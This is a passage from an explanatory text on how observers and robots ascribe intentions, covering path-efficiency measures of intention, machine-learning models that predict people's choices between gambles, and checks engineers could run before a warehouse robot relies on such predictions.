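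Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka then asked 12 people to watch clips from a surveillance camera in a lobby and write down what the person in each clip intended. They treated disagreement among the viewers as a sign that the intention was unclear. Across 11 clips, the measure correlated at −0.685 with disagreement, so viewers tended to agree more about people who moved efficiently.

Two clips account for most of this correlation. One, which shows someone walking straight through the lobby, has the highest score and the least disagreement. The other has the lowest score and the most disagreement. Among the remaining nine clips, the correlation is only about −0.08, so the measure was almost no help in predicting disagreement about them.

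One reason is that people often have several goals in turn. In one clip, a man who walked to a cash machine and later headed back scored 0.41, below the 0.5 cut-off for having an intention. When Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka divided the clip into stages, his walks scored between 0.65 and 0.81.

To predict which goal someone has, they use a different measure. Each possible goal gets the score

shortest distance from start to goal / (distance travelled so far + shortest distance still to go).

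Suppose a woman has walked 6 metres. One door is 10 metres from her starting point and 5 metres from where she is now, so it scores 10/(6 + 5), or 0.91. Another is 8 metres from her starting point and 7 metres from where she is now, so it scores 8/(6 + 7), or 0.62. The observer predicts that she is going to the first door.

In a test of this measure, about 140 students saw a shape start to move towards another and had to place it where they thought a fellow student had meant to put it. Their most common answer scored highest in 13 of the 14 cases, though it tied with other answers in three of these. Choosing the nearest goal would have matched the students in at most five cases, and choosing the arrangement students made most often when placing the shapes freely would have matched them in three. So the path contained information that neither the shape's final position nor students' usual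 preferences could provide.

In the remaining case, the model could not predict the students' most common answer because its list of goals did not include that arrangement, which nobody had chosen when placing the shapes freely. The model's scores are also not probabilities. In one case two goals scored 0.999 and 0.973, but 91 per cent of students chose the first and 1.5 per cent chose the second.

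Both experiments compare the model with human observers, not with anyone's actual intentions. The researchers made up the shapes' paths, so there was no fellow student whose intention the students could get right or wrong. Agreement with people is useful for a robot that needs to interpret movements as people do, but it is much weaker evidence that either the robot or the people can predict what someone will do.

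The measures avoid the objection that any behaviour can be given a goal, but only by leaving out many real goals. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka consider only goals that consist in reaching some final state. This excludes a dancer whose goal is the movement itself, and it gives a score of 0 to a guard who wants to stay at a post. A stone rolling down a hill would score 1, because it keeps getting farther from its starting point. Their full model deals with this by first checking whether the thing can have intentions, which an observer has to know from some other source. They also assume that the agent's beliefs are true, so the method may go wrong for someone walking efficiently towards a shop they wrongly believe is open.

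### Accuracy in predicting people's choices

Researchers have made more direct comparisons using choices between gambles, such as £3 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of £4. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices in almost 10,000 such problems and trained neural networks to predict them. Some networks followed the form of expected utility and had to learn only how people value money, while others had almost no theory built in. The networks with fewer assumptions needed more data, but with enough data they predicted choices better than the classic theories.

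Theory can still be useful when data are plentiful. Tennenholtz, Ori Plonsky and other researchers reported on a 2018 competition to predict such choices. The most successful approach used a behavioural model called BEAST as an input to machine learning. In BEAST, people combine a gamble's average payoff with a few imagined outcomes, which are biased in certain ways. The combined model later predicted choices in large datasets better than neural networks without the theory, and worked well in experiments it had not been trained on.

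Models that rely on data alone have more trouble when conditions change. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024) compared Peterson's online participants with people in a laboratory. The online participants chose more randomly, even when one gamble was plainly better than the other. A network trained on one group can therefore build that group's level of attention into its predictions about people in general.

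The same question arises for Centaur (2025), a language model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in almost all the experiments, and it also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure. Critics doubt that it has learned how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven, so an observer who used it to predict people's performance on a memory test would be badly wrong.

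When an observer has little data, assumptions about what people want and how they choose can make up for some of what is missing. With a lot of data from the same conditions, a flexible model is likely to do better, and combining it with those assumptions may do better still. This evidence is narrow, however, because in most of the gambles the researchers told participants the payoffs and the chances. The comparisons therefore tested assumptions about goals and decision rules much more than the ascription of beliefs, and they provide little evidence about predicting someone whose beliefs the observer has to work out.

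### Checks before relying on a model

Suppose that a warehouse wants its robots to predict where workers will walk by ascribing destinations to them. Before relying on these predictions, its engineers could

- write down the possible destinations, the routes available and what each worker can see before they look at the test data, so that they can't invent a destination to fit each path;
- test the model on new paths, and compare it with guessing, with the rule that workers take the same route as last time, and with a statistical model if there are enough data;
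- find all the explanations that still fit a worker's behaviour and check whether they predict different routes in the situations that matter;
- move some shelves or close an aisle, and test the model again while some workers know about the change and others don't;
- count errors separately for the situations in which a mistake would be most costly.

If the model predicts no better than the rule "same route as last time", the engineers have no reason to ascribe destinations. When several explanations fit the observations, the engineers need to know which is right only if the explanations predict different routes. In that case, a robot should slow down or wait for an observation that distinguishes them.

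How accurate a mental-state model must be depends on what the robot does with its predictions. Suppose that cutting across an aisle saves 1 second if the prediction is right and loses 9 seconds if it is wrong, because the robot has to stop and back up. Cutting across then saves time on average only if the model is right more than 90 per cent of the time. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time could make the robot slower, even if it is far better than guessing.

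A short run of successes doesn't establish that accuracy. A model that is right 87 per cent of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of getting 20 independent predictions right in a row. The engineers would need 29 correct predictions in a row before the chance of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time doing the same fell below 5 per cent. If they then rearrange the warehouse, they will have to start the count again.
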